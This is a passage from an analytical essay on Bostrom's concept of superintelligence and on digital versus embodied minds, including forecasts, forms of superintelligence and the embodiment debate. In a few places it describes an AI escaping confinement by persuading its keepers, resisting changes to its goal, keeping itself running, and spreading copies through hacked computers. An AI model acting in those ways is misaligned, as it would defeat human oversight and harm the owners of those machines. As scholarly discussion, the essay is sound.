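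The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Supercomputer speed would have to double about six times to reach 10¹⁴ and about sixteen times to reach 10¹⁷. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, and expected it to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

These forecasts were good. In an October 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, which was also within his forecast range.

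Human-level AI did not follow in 2005. Bostrom had argued that AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers were no more powerful than an insect's brain, and that better hardware would remove this obstacle. Better hardware did remove it, but the same postscript reports no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Either the lower estimate was too low or the necessary software was still missing.

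His forecast about software was less accurate. He expected programmers to imitate the brain, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about its basic principles by about 2012. He wrote that backpropagation, a method that traces a network's errors backwards to work out how to adjust each connection, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train models with many billions of connections, without having first found out how the brain learns.

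The Blue Brain project, which began in 2005, set out to simulate brain cells in much finer detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his own upper figure. The computing power needed to match a brain depends on how much of this detail matters for thinking, which was unknown.

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom said he would outline the case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Ten years later he added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also make a case against this belief. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

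### "Superintelligence is different"

Bostrom's 2003 paper comes closest to describing a superintelligence as an autonomous agent that emerges. He warns against treating it as just another tool and lists eight unusual features.

Three of Bostrom's claims about superintelligence, including that it might be the last invention people need to make, restate Good's. A fourth is that artificial minds are easy to copy, since an extra copy costs almost nothing once the hardware exists.

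The fifth is that the "emergence of superintelligence may be sudden". Bostrom thought that getting from the AI of 2003 to human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days instead of years. He gives little evidence for this in the paper, and most of the experts he and others later surveyed expected a longer wait. In his 2014 book, Bostrom reports that experts in the combined sample gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. He thought a quick arrival more likely than they did, but warned that the samples were small and such opinions unreliable.

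Bostrom uses "emergence" here only in its plain sense. He assumes that people build the first superintelligence on purpose, or build a slightly less capable machine that improves itself. Unlike Vinge, he is not describing a mind that forms by accident in a network.

The sixth feature is that artificial intellects are "potentially autonomous agents". Bostrom says a general superintelligence would be able to take the initiative and make its own plans, so it may be more accurate to think of it as an agent than as a tool. He accepts, though, that somebody might build a specialised one that could think only about a restricted set of problems.

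Bostrom's definition implies that a superintelligence must be able to act autonomously. Running a business is one of the fields in which it would have to outdo the best people, and that requires making a plan, noticing when it is failing and changing it. The definition does not imply that a superintelligence would do this without being asked. A consultant can write an excellent plan for taking over a rival firm without trying to carry it out.

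The seventh feature is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. People are rarely willing slaves, but Bostrom sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, with no wish to free itself. It could also have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a machine resembles the park-bench machine in the 1998 replies to Vinge, but here Bostrom adds that a well-meaning team might build one by making a big mistake when designing its goals.

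Artificial intellects may not have humanlike psyches. They might easily avoid some human errors but make others that even the most hapless person would not. If they had an inner life, it might be quite unlike ours.

Bostrom leaves the choice of motives to the designers and says this choice is extremely important, because the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering with it. He doubts that confinement would work, because even a machine on an isolated computer that could communicate only through text might persuade its keepers to release it. He cites Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment" as preliminary evidence, but a person played the AI in that experiment, so it shows at most that some people can be persuaded.

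Bostrom is more optimistic about whether good goals would last. If a machine's top goal is X, and it expects that changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, a rational machine will not make the change, because the change is bad by its present standards. Bostrom compares this to friendship, saying that a person who tries to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

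This would help with Yudkowsky's seed AI, whose goals had to survive every rewrite of its code. But the argument covers only deliberate changes, and a programming error can alter a goal accidentally. Bostrom also restricts the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal. He says people have competing drives and may not have a top goal, and he recommends building superintelligence with an explicit goal partly so that the argument will apply. It applies less clearly to a neural network whose goals, if it has any, came from training.

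### Speed, collective and quality

In the 2014 book Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A *speed superintelligence* can do what a person can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines one running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to fall for several hours.

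The thesis is believable, since at that speed a four-hour afternoon lasts 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The teacup is an exaggeration, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes. The example does show a limit of speed, since a thesis that required growing wheat would still take a season. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, notes Bostrom's partial remedy, which is for such a mind to be very small or to live in a virtual world, where things can happen at its own pace.

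Bostrom had called this "weak superintelligence" in 1998, a term similar to Vinge's earlier "weak superhumanity". It fits the general definition awkwardly because a fast mind would be far ahead in fields where people run out of time, such as writing software to a deadline, but might be no better than the person it was copied from in fields where people run out of ideas.

A *collective superintelligence*, as worded in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. An example would be a research network of a hundred million scientists who shared their results so well that the network outdid all of present-day science. This form is best at work that divides into parts, and it can improve by adding members or organising them better.

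Adding members to a group may achieve less than it seems to. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blames poor organisation, because scientists cannot read most of what their colleagues publish. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, thinks the early discoveries were easier, and says each of his own experiments was much more complicated than the last. The data fit either explanation, and the lists may undercount recent work whose importance is not yet clear. Under either explanation, a group with ten times as many members is unlikely to be ten times as good at science.

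A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals. No number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would write a contract. A quality superintelligence could likewise do things that people in practice cannot do at all.

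This form matters most to the definition and is the hardest to show possible, because nobody can give an example of a thought that people are unable to have. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who saw good mathematical reasons why intelligence might reach a limit as problems become exponentially more complex, and suggested that people may face the same limit. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If Bengio was right, machines might become as smart as people and have quick access to much more knowledge, which he considered very different from superintelligence. But he called any answer an informed guess. In a line collected by organism.earth, Bostrom instead thinks that people are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that they filled the role because they got there first.

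Bostrom says that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do itself, but have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough team of ordinary minds could spend what felt to them like centuries working out how to build a better kind of mind. This assumes that ordinary minds could solve that problem given enough time. Vinge denied that extra time would bring a dog to human insight, but people have the advantage of already doing AI research.

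### Companies and the scientific community

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. He pointed out that "you can't have a real-time conversation with 'the scientific community'". In 2003 he added that such groups are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects. Yet in 2014 a group was one of his three examples of what a superintelligence might be.

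The two positions agree that no group that exists today is superintelligent. Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any present organisation, and *Are corporations superintelligent?*, a short explainer, concludes that companies are collective intelligences but fall short of this standard. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once because the work can be divided into tasks that people can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and according to the explainer, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have matched Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

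The 2003 and 2014 definitions differ on future groups. If the network of a hundred million scientists were organised as loosely as science is now, Bostrom's 2003 definition would exclude it, however much it discovered, because nothing about it would make it a single intellect. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence would include it. In the 2014 book he contrasts a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with a "unified super-intellect", so being loosely integrated no longer disqualifies a group.

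The other reason he gave in 1998 also no longer holds. His general definition of 2014 requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, but his definition of collective superintelligence requires it only in many very general domains. The network might therefore be a collective superintelligence even if it could not hold a conversation in real time, though that inability would make it fail the general definition in the same book.

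Bostrom also holds groups to a different standard from individual minds, which have to outperform humans. A group has to outperform every existing cognitive system, including existing groups. He fixes that standard at the level of the early twenty-first century, and remarks that by the standards of the Pleistocene, present-day humanity might already be approaching collective superintelligence. Groups need a separate standard because large organisations, such as car manufacturers, already outdo any individual at many tasks and would otherwise come close to qualifying.

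Bostrom never excluded groups as such, but he required them to be integrated. His 1998 paper lists a set of networked computers among the possible superintelligences. Most of this can therefore be reconciled if "superintelligence" on its own means a unified intellect and "collective superintelligence" means a group with comparable power, whether or not it is unified. Only some collective superintelligences would then be superintelligences in the strict sense. Bostrom does not propose this reading, and it fits poorly with his description of all three as "forms" of the same thing.

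The choice affects whether a superintelligence is an agent. The four conditions for treating a network as one agent require its parts to work mostly towards a common outcome and to change course together when something blocks it. A hundred million scientists with rival theories and rival employers might transform the world without meeting those conditions. It would make no sense to ask what such a superintelligence wanted, because it would not want any one thing. The question would make sense for a unified intellect, though that might not be an agent either.

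### Five paths

Bostrom describes five ways in which superintelligence might come about:

- *Artificial intelligence.* Programmers write or train software that thinks, whether or not it resembles a brain.
- *Whole brain emulation.* Technicians scan thin slices of a brain, assemble a three-dimensional map of its neurons and connections, and run a model of it on a computer.
- *Biological enhancement.* People improve human brains through genetic selection, genetic engineering, drugs or better nutrition.
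- *Brain-computer interfaces.* Surgeons connect a person's brain directly to a computer.
- *Networks and organisations.* People find better ways to work together, with help from computers. Past examples in Bostrom's 2009 essay include scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the patent system.

These are Vinge's four routes plus brain emulation. An emulation would have a human mind but no human body, so even if it remembered having one, it would be a computational agent in the terms used here.

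According to one summary of the book's second chapter, having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. As with Vinge's routes, this is true only to the extent that the paths can fail independently. Emulation and interfaces both depend on detailed knowledge of the brain, and emulation and AI both depend on fast computers.

Bostrom thinks AI is the path most likely to lead to superintelligence. According to Brundage, Bostrom credits digital minds with "enormous" advantages in hardware and software, such as being easy to copy, edit and enlarge. A biological brain has to fit inside a skull, and improving one by genetic selection means waiting some twenty years for the child to grow up. These are reasons why AI could go furthest, but in 2009 Bostrom was less sure which path would get there first. He thought methods based on the brain were more certain to succeed eventually,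 because researchers can take apart a working example piece by piece, but something less natural might well succeed sooner. The AI models of the 2020s support this second guess so far, since they borrow little from the brain beyond the idea of connected neurons.

Bostrom's low opinion of brain-computer interfaces is more controversial. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, records his view that they are unlikely to produce superintelligence. A reader who commented on it thought it at least plausible that interfaces would come first, because doctors would begin by treating blindness and mental illness, and these medical uses would prepare the way for enhancement. This is a good argument that interfaces will improve, but it does not show that they would make anyone superintelligent, since a patient who recovers her sight gains a sense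 that most people already have.

Bostrom rejects interfaces as too difficult but takes emulation seriously, and these positions are in some tension. To emulate a brain, engineers have to know which of its details they can leave out, and that knowledge would also help them connect a brain to a computer. Bostrom could reply that engineers emulating a brain need to know only how each small part behaves, while those designing an interface have to find out what the brain's signals mean.

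Bostrom also considers whether the internet might "wake up". He says this seems more fanciful than improving organisations, but he finds it conceivable that a system on the web could have the computing power and everything else needed for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and become superintelligent once it acquired that ingredient. This is more definite than Vinge's proposal, since something specific sets off the change. But the missing ingredient would presumably be a good enough learning or reasoning program, which somebody would probably have written. In that case the superintelligence would have come by the first path, artificial intelligence, with the internet supplying the resources.

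### Does the definition need a definition of intelligence?

Bostrom's book carefully defines superintelligence but gives no general definition of intelligence. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the book in Scientific American, calls it an "embarrassing fact" about the whole subject that nobody understands what "intelligence" means, and says this makes any forecast very uncertain.

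In 2009 Bostrom wrote that by intelligence he meant the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. In the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he explains general intelligence in machines as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Brundage reports that when Bostrom later discusses goals, he treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve them, much as Legg and Hutter do. These descriptions overlap but are not equivalent, since a person can be wise about which goals are worth having and still be poor at achieving any of them.

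Bostrom's definition avoids the word "intelligence" and refers instead to "cognitive performance" in particular domains, which people can compare without a theory of intelligence. A hospital, for example, can test whether a program diagnoses pneumonia more accurately than its doctors do. Making such comparisons in every domain of interest would take a long time, but it would still not require defining intelligence.

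The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for arguments about how a superintelligence would arise. Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2014 that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. On this view, there is no one place to improve it, and Hanson could not see how a single project would improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. His view doesn't change what would count as a superintelligence, but if he is right, a machine might come to meet Bostrom's definition one domain at a time, over decades, with parts from many companies.

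### Is the picture of one goal-driven mind too narrow?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence is possible and might follow human-level AI within years. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), he objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky see every intelligent system as a "reward-maximizer", which tries to maximise some fixed quantity. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises itself and develops together with its surroundings, outgrowing its earlier aims somewhat as children do.

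Goertzel also argues that a system that insisted on keeping its goals would be at a disadvantage. Suppose one AI can build any successor it likes, while its rival will build only successors that share the rival's own goals. The first AI has more designs to choose from, so it should be able to build the stronger successor. This is a real difficulty for Bostrom's argument that goals would last, but it assumes that the first AI has the goal of building strong successors, and that this goal lasts from one successor to the next.

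Goertzel's objection does not count against Bostrom's definition, since none of its wordings mentions rewards or fixed goals. An open-ended intelligence that greatly outperformed people in virtually all domains would also be a superintelligence. Goertzel disputes Bostrom's account of what such a mind would probably do, which depends on the further claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

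One of his points does apply to the definition: he says that "level of intelligence" is ill-defined, because possible minds vary so much that there may be no single best way to rank them. One might be excellent at mathematics and very bad at negotiation, and another the reverse. That is true, but Bostrom's definition does not need a complete ranking. If two machines each greatly outdo people in every domain of interest, both are superintelligent, even if nobody can say which is more intelligent. This reply does not defend Bostrom's placing of the village idiot and Einstein at two points on one line, because that does assume a single ranking.

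### Which domains, and how many of them?

The last few words of the 2014 definition are its least precise part. "Virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions, and that number depends on how one divides up the domains. Suppose a machine is far better than people in nine domains out of ten and fails only at medicine. It has mastered 90 per cent of the domains. If one splits medicine into ten specialties, the same machine has mastered nine domains out of nineteen, or 47 per cent.

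Bostrom does not specify who has to be interested in a domain for it to count as "of interest". A government might care about weapons and codebreaking, and a film studio about scripts. But the phrase excludes trivial domains, such as guessing the number of hairs on a particular dog. Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality makes some restriction of this kind unavoidable.

Goertzel endorses Chalmers's reply that an intelligence explosion needs only some important ability that can keep improving, however vague "intelligence" may be. But this reply does not help anyone decide whether a particular machine has reached the threshold.

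A better defence is that a vague definition can still have clear cases. A man of two metres is tall, even though there is no exact height at which people become tall. Similarly, a machine as far beyond Einstein as Bostrom imagines would count as a superintelligence whichever domains were on the list, and a pocket calculator would not. The definition is good enough for discussing machines that far ahead of people. It is least useful for the first machine that might qualify, which would probably be far ahead of people in many domains, slightly ahead in others and behind in a few.

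## A computational agent compared with an agent in a human body

This section compares a computational agent, which exists as running software, with a human-embodied agent, which thinks with a living brain in a human body. Bostrom expected computers to suit a superintelligence much better than brains do. His 2014 book lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) had already surveyed most of these advantages and considered what each would depend on.

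### Speed, signals and size

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while optical links between processors can carry them at up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

Slow signals limit how big a brain can be if its parts are to work closely together. If any part must be able to send a message to any other and get an answer within 10 milliseconds, the message has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. At 120 metres a second, it covers 0.6 metres in that time, so a spherical brain could be at most 0.6 metres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, which is the size of a dwarf planet.

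| | Human brain | Electronic computer | Computer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one element | 200 firings a second | 2 billion cycles a second | 10 million times |
| Speed of signals | 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million times |
| Largest volume with a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ | About 5 × 10¹⁸ times |

The limit in the last row is more than 80 times the volume of a human brain, which is about 0.0013 cubic metres. The skull and the food supply restrict the brain to far less than that. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can connect it to computers in another.

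Memory is harder to compare. Bostrom quotes an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone. But by the figures in his 1998 paper, the brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, which at one bit each would store 500,000 times as much. His point about working memory is more reliable. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, so they have to work through a contract with thirty linked clauses a few clauses at a time. A mind that could hold all thirty might immediately see where two of them conflict.

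If a mind ran a million times faster than a human one, as in Vinge's story of the prisoner, it would have about 19,000 years of thinking time for each week in the outside world. A human body would be nearly useless to it, because each second of muscle movement would feel like 11.6 days. Sotala points out that even a mind 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

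### Why clock speed is not speed of thought

The ten-million-fold difference between neurons and processors does not make software think ten million times faster. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the reasons for a language model running on an A100, a graphics chip widely used for AI:

1. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching a number from even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks.
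2. The model's basic operation is to multiply large grids of numbers. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any such multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one big enough to use the chip efficiently.
3. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other. That makes 200 multiplications, or 20 milliseconds.
4. At the end of this the model has produced one token, which is a word or a piece of one. It can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second.

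Each token takes about 28 million ticks of the clock. In the same 20 milliseconds, a neuron can fire about four times.

Adding chips can speed up a language model only so far. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, each step needs the token from the step before, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps however many chips are available. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but they must exchange results. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this communication sets the maximum speed, and predicts that actual speeds will be lower, partly because companies can serve a model more cheaply if they run it more slowly.

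Speeds measured in 2026 are mostly close to Erdil's estimate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, recorded about 91 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began offering selected customers up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

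The faster service shows that computers can exceed 50 tokens a second. It runs on chips made by Cerebras, which Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as wafer-sized processors that keep computing and memory close together. Diario TI also cautions that 750 tokens a second is a maximum reported by OpenAI, which has not explained how often customers reach it. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post for Cerebras, claims that the service is 11 times as fast as Fable 5. This implies 68 tokens a second for Fable 5, a quarter less than Artificial Analysis measured in June.

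A comment under Erdil's post equates 50 tokens with roughly 20 words and assumes that a quick typist writes one word a second. On those figures, a model producing 750 tokens a second writes 300 times as fast as the typist. A week of its output equals nearly six years of nonstop typing, far less than 19,000 years. The ratio also overstates the difference in thinking speed, because models write out much more of their working than people do. Fable 5 produced about 139,000 tokens, or some 55,000 words, for each work task in Artificial Analysis's test, and few office jobs require a person to write that much first.

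Thinking is also only part of most tasks. Artificial Analysis estimated that Fable 5 would need about 28.5 minutes per task, with 3.1 minutes spent running tools, such as other programs, and the rest spent writing 139,000 tokens. If the same model wrote 750 tokens a second, about eight times faster, the writing would take 3.1 minutes and the whole task 6.2. The task would then be less than five times faster.

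This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses to show why more processors may bring only a modest gain in speed. If a share *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole job becomes

*1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)*

times faster. For the Fable 5 task, *f* is about 0.89. Even if *n* is a million, the job becomes only about nine times faster, because the tools still take 3.1 minutes. Faster tools would raise that limit, but a task that includes a phone call to a supplier would still have to wait for the supplier.

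Some commenters on Erdil's post defend the possibility of a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain. One imagines hardware with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections. He estimates that it could reach about that speed, but would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, the successor to the A100. Erdil's argument does not rule this out, since it concerns chips that reuse the same circuits for every layer. The commenter doubts that anyone would build it, because slower machines that many customers share would earn more from the same silicon.

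### Copying, editing and sharing memories

A computational agent can be copied, which increases the number of agents rather than the speed of one. The only cost of a copy is the hardware that runs it, and the copy starts with everything the original knew. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala cites, and the child does not inherit her parents' knowledge.

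The number of copies depends on how much computing one mind needs. Sotala imagines a digital mind that spreads by hacking computers, and uses the highest estimate he found for the size of a hijacked network, 350,000 machines. If each were a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of 2012, together they could perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Sotala assumes that a mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, so the network could run 12,000 copies. It could run 120 if a mind needs 10¹⁵, Erdil's figure for a human brain, and one if a mind needs 10¹⁷, the higher estimate in Bostrom's 1998 paper.

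Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the quarrels of human organisations. This works for a goal about the world, such as curing malaria. But if the original wanted to own a particular house, the copies would be rivals, each wanting the house for itself. Sotala sees the same danger for copied human minds, which may cooperate no better than people do. He cites Robin Hanson's argument that owners would go on copying such workers until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware.

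Digital minds might also share memories directly. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies of a program synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows what the others learned in the past hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have. Two people who learn French store it in different patterns of connections, so one person's pattern would mean nothing if it were copied into the other's brain.

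Most of these advantages are greater if a mind is easy to change. A digital mind could make thousands of altered copies of itself, test them for a long time and delete the ones that got worse, which a surgeon cannot do with a patient's brain. Sotala also cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

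But being able to edit an AI does not mean knowing which edits to make. Sotala expected that designers could deliberately build an AI to be easy to understand. The leading models of the 2020s are hard to understand because training, rather than an engineer, sets each of their billions of internal numbers. Engineers can change any of these numbers without knowing what it does. Trial and error on copies still works, though it is slower and needs a great deal of hardware.

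### Boundary, upkeep and ending

A person's skin marks fairly well where she ends and her surroundings begin, even if she relies on glasses and a diary. The boundary of a computational agent is less obvious. Suppose a company runs the same model on 1,000 computers, each with its own customer and its own notes. The stored file is not an agent, because it does nothing until a computer runs it. Bennett's complaint about computational dualism is correct to that extent. The 1,000 running copies would be a single agent only if their actions mostly combined to produce one outcome, and copies that work for rival firms do not meet that condition.

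Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that engineers set a machine's boundary by deciding what counts as its inputs and outputs. A program that labels photographs will never become sensitive to the temperature of its processor, even if that would help it label them. Nobody specifies the inputs and outputs of living things, and they have evolved new senses where these were useful. This applies more to species than to individuals, since no person grows a new sense organ because she needs one.

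The two kinds of agent also differ in whether they maintain themselves. A human body digests food, fights infections and heals cuts, and hunger drives a person to find food. A computer does none of this for itself. Beaulieu and Kriegman give the example of a phone, which does not "care" whether anyone charges it. A programmer can make it beep when the battery is low, but if the battery runs out, the owner can charge it the next day and it will work as before.

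This also affects how the agent ends. A person dies when her brain stops working for good. People can pause a program, restart it or restore it from a backup, so if a copy fails an hour after its last backup, it loses only an hour's learning. Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades, whereas people can move a program to a new computer when the old one wears out. However, someone has to keep both the file and a machine that can run it, and many old computer games survive on disks that almost no working machine can read.

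### Where the motives come from

People inherit hunger, fear and affection from ancestors who survived partly because they had them, and upbringing shapes people's other motives. Sotala regards self-interest as a natural result of this history, since it made organisms more likely to live long enough to breed. A computational agent gets its motives from its designers, its training or its instructions, and those motives need not include a fear of death. Such an agent also need not get bored. Even a digital copy of a person could avoid fatigue if its owner saved it while it was fresh and restored that version whenever it tired.

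A program with no fear of death might still try to keep running, because it cannot pursue a goal once it has stopped. This motive would be weaker if a thousand copies shared the goal, because losing one would barely affect the outcome, so that copy would have little reason to protect itself. A soldier still wants to live even if he has a thousand equally good comrades and his death would barely affect the battle.

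An agent that can edit its own mind can also change its motives. Sotala imagines a digital copy of a person that is so distressed by the deaths of friends that it makes itself believe they are alive, and then no longer wants to correct the false belief. People can dull grief with alcohol, but the effect wears off. Whether great intelligence could be combined with any goal at all is a separate question that applies to both kinds of agent.

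### Mixed cases

Several of the routes that Vinge and Bostrom described would produce agents that combine properties of both kinds.

| Case | Where the thinking happens | Can it be copied? | Motives at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically enhanced person | Living brain | No | Human |
| Person with a brain-computer interface | Brain and computer | Only the part in the computer | Human, perhaps altered by the software |
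| Whole brain emulation | Computer | Yes | Those of the person scanned |
| Software that controls a robot | Computer | Yes, but each copy needs a robot to act physically | Whatever designers and training gave it |

A genetically enhanced person might be far more intelligent than anyone alive but would still have none of the ten digital advantages, since her neurons would be no faster than anyone else's.

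The owner of a brain emulation could pause it, copy it and speed it up, but nobody would have designed it to be easy to edit. It might also need a very large computer. Sotala cites an estimate that running one at normal speed would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much of the brain's detail must be simulated.

Brain-computer interfaces are the hardest case to classify. Sotala mentions "exocortices", implants that would gradually take over the work of the brain's outer layer. If an implant did this over twenty years, the person would not become a computational agent on any particular day. Amdahl's law would also limit how much the implant could speed up the person's thinking. If signals between living neurons still took up half the time of each thought, even an infinitely fast implant would only double its speed.

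A robot's software is a computational agent that has a body but does not depend on that particular body. If the robot is destroyed, its owner can load the same program into another robot. The program can think as fast as its hardware allows, but it can move the robot's arms only as fast as their motors allow.

### Chips, power and people

A computational agent still depends on the physical world, and at present it needs more power than a brain does. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and an H100 GPU draws 700 watts. According to Diario TI, OpenAI and Cerebras agreed in January 2026 to add 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages up to 2028. That much power could run 37.5 million brains, though the computers will serve many customers at once.

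A computational agent needs people too. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) use a thought experiment to show how much a mind can do without a body. They imagine a language model that operates on the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It could sell code or data processing, but it relies on a cooperative human to transfer the money, prove his identity to websites and get past the checks that keep programs out. It also relies on others for computing and energy, which Ma and Narayanan assume cost almost nothing.

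Butler pointed out this dependence on people in 1863. People depend on one another as well, and few office workers could grow their own food. But human beings lived for most of their history without factories, while no computer has made its own chips or repaired its own power lines. Robots might eventually do this work. The agent would then no longer need people, but it would still need mines, factories and power stations.

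### Turing's brain without a body

Needing hardware and helpers is different from needing a body to think. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing had to choose between building a thinking machine with a body and building one without. He wrote that one way would be to take a man and replace each part with machinery, using cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where it would be a serious danger to ordinary citizens, and it would still know nothing of food, sex or sport.

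Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body", with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as subjects such a machine could study. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on the senses and on moving about to be feasible.

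Turing thought that giving a machine a body would probably work, but he decided to try without one. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) overstates his position when it cites Turing's report for the view that true machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world.

### The embodiment thesis

The embodiment thesis holds that intelligence depends on a body. Its best-known supporters gave different reasons for it, and some of those reasons support only a weaker claim.

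The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people cope with everyday life through bodily skills and a sense of what matters, and that nobody could write these down as rules. For example, someone who sits down at a table does not first consult a list of facts about chairs. Dreyfus was criticizing programs that followed explicit rules. Part of his criticism does not apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples and their makers do not have to state the rules.

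The roboticist Rodney Brooks started from the body, building robots with layers of simple behaviour that he describes in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). One layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards places it can see. None of these layers needs a detailed internal map, because the robot can look at the room. Brooks also argued that moving and sensing must be the hard part of intelligence, since they took far longer to evolve than language and reasoning. This argument has the same weakness as Good's 1962 argument from evolutionary time.

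According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in 1999 that an animal's movement depends on its shape, weight distribution and friction with the ground as well as on commands from the brain. Engineers have built pairs of legs that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. This shows that a good body can save a great deal of computation, but not that a mind without a body would be worse at abstract tasks such as algebra.

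Infants learn how objects behave by grasping and dropping them. In her "embodiment hypothesis" of 2005, the psychologist Linda Smith argued that human thinking grows out of this kind of activity. Her claim is plausible for children, but it leaves open whether a different kind of mind could develop the same abilities in another way.

Supporters of embodiment also argue that words get their meaning from contact with the things they stand for, and that this contact requires a body. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go endlessly from one unknown symbol to another. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

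### Replies to the thesis

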